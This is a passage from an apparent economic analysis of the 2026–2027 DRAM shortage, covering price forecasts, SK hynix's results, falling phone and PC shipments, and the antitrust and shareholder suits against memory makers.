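| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | 134 |

Counterpoint expected smaller increases until early 2027 and stable prices from about the middle of the year. Neither firm forecast a fall in 2027.

Memory was still hard to get even as price increases slowed. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reported TrendForce's reasons for each product. Server DRAM was still in short supply, but the price ranges in long-term agreements limited how much some sellers could raise prices. Phone memory prices had already risen so much that further large increases were difficult. PC makers expected laptop sales to weaken as machines built with expensive memory reached the shops, but they kept buying memory because they feared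 tighter supply in 2027.

Because memory prices were high, some PC brands were also considering GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, to reduce costs, just as its makers were phasing it out.

*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who were much more pessimistic. They expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. They probably meant the supply left for buyers without large supply agreements, since total output could not fall that far while the fabs were full and growing. TrendForce also thought the supply of PC memory might shrink in 2027 as makers moved capacity to servers.

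TrendForce expected HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or roughly $860 to $1,580 for a 36-gigabyte (288-gigabit) stack. The contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip in May 2026 was $2.50 per gigabit. That difference is small given that HBM4 needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, although DDR4 was unusually scarce, which raised its price and narrowed the gap.

### SK hynix's third-quarter results

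SK hynix (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won and operating profit of 83.3 trillion won. The operating margin was 80 percent, up from 76 percent in the second quarter. Revenue grew 32 percent from the second quarter and operating profit grew 38 percent, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). Operating costs rose only from 18.8 to 21.3 trillion won, so about 90 percent of the additional revenue was again profit.

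Net profit fell 58 percent from the second quarter, to 39.8 trillion won, according to Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand*. The second quarter had included the large gains outside the memory business, so the fall is not a sign of weaker chip sales.

SK hynix planned to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, according to Nam, roughly twice what it expected to invest that year. At the end of September it still had 98.7 trillion won more in cash than in debt. A shortage of sites with power, water and builders limited its construction, rather than a lack of money. The company could hardly have spent the same sum on fabs at once, but the payout gave shareholders a large part of the profits from prices Chey called abnormal.

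### Fewer and more expensive devices

The market researcher IDC quantified chipflation in a forecast published on 2 December. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027. The table combines those figures with the shipments in 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). The earlier prices, the spending before 2027 and the PC total for 2025 are calculated from IDC's percentages.

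| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1,267 million | 1,090 million | 953 million |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | – | 180 million |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Spending on smartphones | $576 billion | $638 billion | $650 billion |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

By these figures, people will spend 13 percent more on phones in 2027 than in 2025 and get 25 percent fewer. The whole decline is in phones under $200, whose number falls by 353 million, while the number of phones above $200 rises from 734 to 773 million. Some of this drop comes from price increases, because a phone that goes from $180 to $220 is no longer counted in the cheaper group.

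The rise in the average price also overstates how much individual phones have gone up in price. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) pointed out that the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if no price changes. If phones under $200 cost $150 on average and the average within each price group stayed the same from 2025 to 2027, the overall average would still rise by 27 percent, a little over half of the 50 percent increase in the table.

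Makers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter of 2026, 22 percent fewer than a year earlier and the largest fall on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). In August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) had forecast a 16.7 percent fall for the year in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. In December, IDC forecast a smaller fall of 14 percent for 2026 but cut its 2027 total by 72 million phones, so it now expects more of the decline to come in 2027.

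IDC expected PC prices to rise 15.7 percent in 2027 and told buyers the 2026 holiday season might be their last chance to get a mainstream laptop at a budget price.

### Why cheap phones suffer most

Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone than of an expensive one. A phone that sells for $150 might have $100 of parts, including $20 of memory. If memory prices quadruple, the memory costs $80 and the parts cost $160, so memory's share of the parts cost rises from 20 to 50 percent. To recover the additional $60, the maker has to charge $210, or 40 percent more.

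A $1,000 phone might have $450 of parts, including $45 of memory. The same price rise adds $135, or 13.5 percent of the retail price. Its maker also earns more profit per phone and can absorb some of the increase. The maker of the cheap phone cannot do that, and it cannot remove much memory either, because the software needs a minimum amount to run.

Buyers of cheap phones are also the most likely to put off a purchase when the price rises. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that shipments would fall most this year where such phones are most common, dropping 23 percent in the Middle East and Africa but only 6.3 percent in North America. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) had already called the market for phones under $100, which made up 171 million phones, "permanently uneconomical." This implies that many buyers will not get a new phone at that price even after the shortage.

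### Who pays for the increase

Cloud companies account for most of the world's spending on DRAM. At the third-quarter rate, that spending is about $770 billion a year, more than IDC expects people to spend on all smartphones in 2027, so phone buyers cannot be paying for most of it. The cloud companies will try to recover the money from customers of their AI services.

Device makers pass much of their share of the higher memory costs on to buyers. IDC expected every major phone brand to raise prices by 10 to 30 percent. Apple can raise prices more easily than most because it sells mainly expensive phones. IDC expected iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8 percent in 2027, to 247 million, and Android shipments to fall by 15.8 percent, to 660 million. It expected the whole phone market in China, where many makers compete at the low end, to shrink by 16.2 percent.

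People who keep an old phone or go without one are also worse off, although their loss doesn't appear in any accounts. Chey was right that expensive memory would raise device prices and reduce sales. The memory market had not shrunk by December.

### The US antitrust case

Some buyers do not accept that AI demand explains the prices. On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in a federal court in northern California (*Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics*), according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing*. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM, which would break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels.

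The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who bought the chips indirectly, for example inside a computer. Federal law generally does not let indirect buyers claim damages, so the plaintiffs also rely on the laws of California, Florida, Minnesota, New York and Wisconsin. Both sides agree that the state claims will succeed or fail with the federal one.

LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegations that the makers cut production from late 2022, then moved capacity to HBM, and between April and June 2025 all announced that they would wind down DDR4. The plaintiffs also allege that none of them meaningfully expanded ordinary DRAM production as prices soared. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that in a competitive market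 at least one maker would have produced more to win sales from the others.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it "essentially a repackaged version" of an earlier suit, according to Vickers (2026) in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron say US antitrust claims over DRAM repackaged*. That suit concerned their production between 2016 and 2018, and an appeals court upheld its dismissal in 2022. *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (James, 2026) noted that federal courts had twice refused to infer an agreement from parallel production cuts. The companies also said booming demand for AI was an obvious and innocent explanation.

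Samsung and SK hynix, then called Hynix, previously pleaded guilty to fixing prices in a DRAM cartel that ended in 2002. TechSpot lists Micron among the guilty companies, but Micron cooperated with the US Justice Department and avoided prosecution.

In mid-November Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the new case. She had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, so she did not find that a cartel existed. Competitors may lawfully watch and copy one another, and the plaintiffs therefore needed additional facts that suggested an agreement. She found several:

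- All three makers committed capacity to HBM under long-term contracts, while Samsung and SK hynix reportedly refused such contracts to large buyers of ordinary DRAM.
- Micron decided in December 2025 to close Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand, when memory prices were soaring.
- Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new DRAM plants.
- All three decided to leave DDR4 in the same quarter, although it was still in wide use.
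- In January 2026 they began asking customers nearly identical questions about how they would use the memory they ordered.

She did agree with the companies that the move to HBM proved little by itself, because HBM was more profitable when the move began. She also agreed that the three had not acted in parallel on DDR3, an even older type, because Micron had kept making it. She gave no weight to meetings at industry conferences, because the plaintiffs had not identified what the companies told each other.

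The companies have until 7 December to answer the complaint, and the judge has scheduled a first conference for 12 January 2027 to discuss how to run the case. The plaintiffs can then seek internal documents, which matter more than anything in the ruling.

### Telling a cartel from a shortage

High prices and full order books are consistent with both independent decisions and a cartel. The test is whether each maker would have acted as it did if it had expected its rivals to expand. A maker serves its own interest when it moves wafers to a more profitable product, but it may be part of a cartel if it turns down profitable orders because it knows its rivals will do the same.

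The judge thought the refusal to expand looked like a choice "no reasonable firm would make without a prior agreement". The economics are less clear. In the earlier model of expansion, a maker with a quarter of the market lost money by expanding alone at an elasticity of 0.3, so it would hold back even without an agreement. At an elasticity of 1 it made money by expanding, so holding back is harder to explain without one.

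The makers were also recovering from the slump in 2023 and 2024, which gave them an ordinary reason to postpone fabs. Chinese competition could explain why they left DDR4 together. The judge did not consider that explanation because it was not in the complaint, but the companies can present evidence for it later.

The questionnaires are the plaintiffs' best evidence. Similar questions are unsurprising, because every maker wants to know during a shortage whether a customer is hoarding. Nearly identical questions adopted at almost the same time are more suspicious, but a customer who bought from all three makers could have passed one maker's form to another. Drafts and emails would show where the wording came from.

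Messages in which the makers exchanged production plans or promised to hold back output would be strong evidence of a cartel. Internal papers showing that each maker lacked clean-room space, and ordered machines as soon as it had some, would support the shortage explanation. The fabs approved since July are consistent with a shortage, but they are weak evidence about decisions made between 2022 and 2025. A company accused of limiting supply also has a reason to announce new plants.

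AI demand is real, but an agreement could also have made the resulting shortage worse. The plaintiffs would then have to estimate what prices would have been without the agreement, and could recover only for the difference.

### The shareholder suit

Shareholders have brought a separate suit claiming that SK hynix hid the antitrust risk when it listed on Nasdaq. Under US law, people who buy newly issued shares can sue over a misleading prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive them. They must show that the prospectus left out or misstated something important to investors.

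SK hynix can argue that investors could have known about the antitrust complaint, because it became public on 25 June, two weeks before the date of the final prospectus. The shareholders would have a stronger argument if the memory makers had coordinated, because SK hynix would then have known that part of its profit came from an illegal agreement. Their suit therefore depends partly on what the antitrust plaintiffs can prove.

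### When the shortage might end

Forecasts of the end of the shortage range from 2027 to after 2030, partly because forecasters mean different things by it.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | February 2026 | Memory prices stabilise by mid-2027 |
| TrendForce | June 2026 | No significant new capacity before the second half of 2028 |
| Jim Handy | October 2026 | Supply does not catch up before 2029 if AI investment keeps growing |
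| SK hynix | August and October 2026 | Shortage lasts through 2030 |
| Counterpoint | November 2026 | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 |
| IDC | December 2026 | Supply improves in the second half of 2028 at the earliest |

Memory prices can stop rising long before buyers can get all the memory they want, and they can stay above their old level long after supply improves. Prices could plausibly level off in the second half of 2027, with supply improving from late 2028 and the shortage ending in 2029 or 2030. Phone sales would recover only slowly. IDC expected sales of 982 million phones in 2028, 3.1 percent more than in 2027 but still far below 2025.

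Between February and December, IDC moved its date for some relief more than a year later. TrendForce also underestimated price increases in 2025 and early 2026. Both errors were in the same direction, which is a reason to favour the later dates, but forecasts made during a boom tend not to predict when customers will stop ordering.

SK hynix benefits from the expectation of a long shortage, which helps it sign five-year agreements and supports its share price. It argues that AI investment has spread from a few technology giants to ordinary companies and governments, as Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026) reported. It also says that new production processes are becoming harder to develop and new plants take a long time to build. The supply argument is well founded, but the demand argument is weaker because TrendForce already expected memory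 to take about two thirds of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027. Memory is of little use without processors, buildings and electricity, so these companies cannot let its share grow much further.

A fall in AI spending would probably end the shortage sooner than any new fab would, but it might not help PC makers quickly. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reported that IDC's analysts did not expect PC sales to rebound even if AI demand cooled. If memory prices returned to 2024 levels, as Handy forecast, PC buyers would be better off, but people who have just paid a high price for a computer will not buy another soon.

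Investors became less confident during the autumn, and chip shares lost about a quarter of their value in October and November, while SK hynix was reporting record profits. Shares can fall when profits are high because their price reflects profits expected over many years. Suppose a company earns 100 a year during the boom and 20 a year afterwards, and investors discount future profits by 10 percent a year. If they expect the boom to last four more years, until the end of 2030, the company is worth about 454. If they expect it to last only until the end of 2028, the company is worth about 339, or 25 percent less.

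The fall in chip shares is about as large as one would expect if investors had stopped believing SK hynix's date for the end of the shortage and accepted IDC's. It is only a rough guide to their view of the shortage, because some of the chip companies make no memory and the shares also fell because investors worried about how AI companies would finance their spending.
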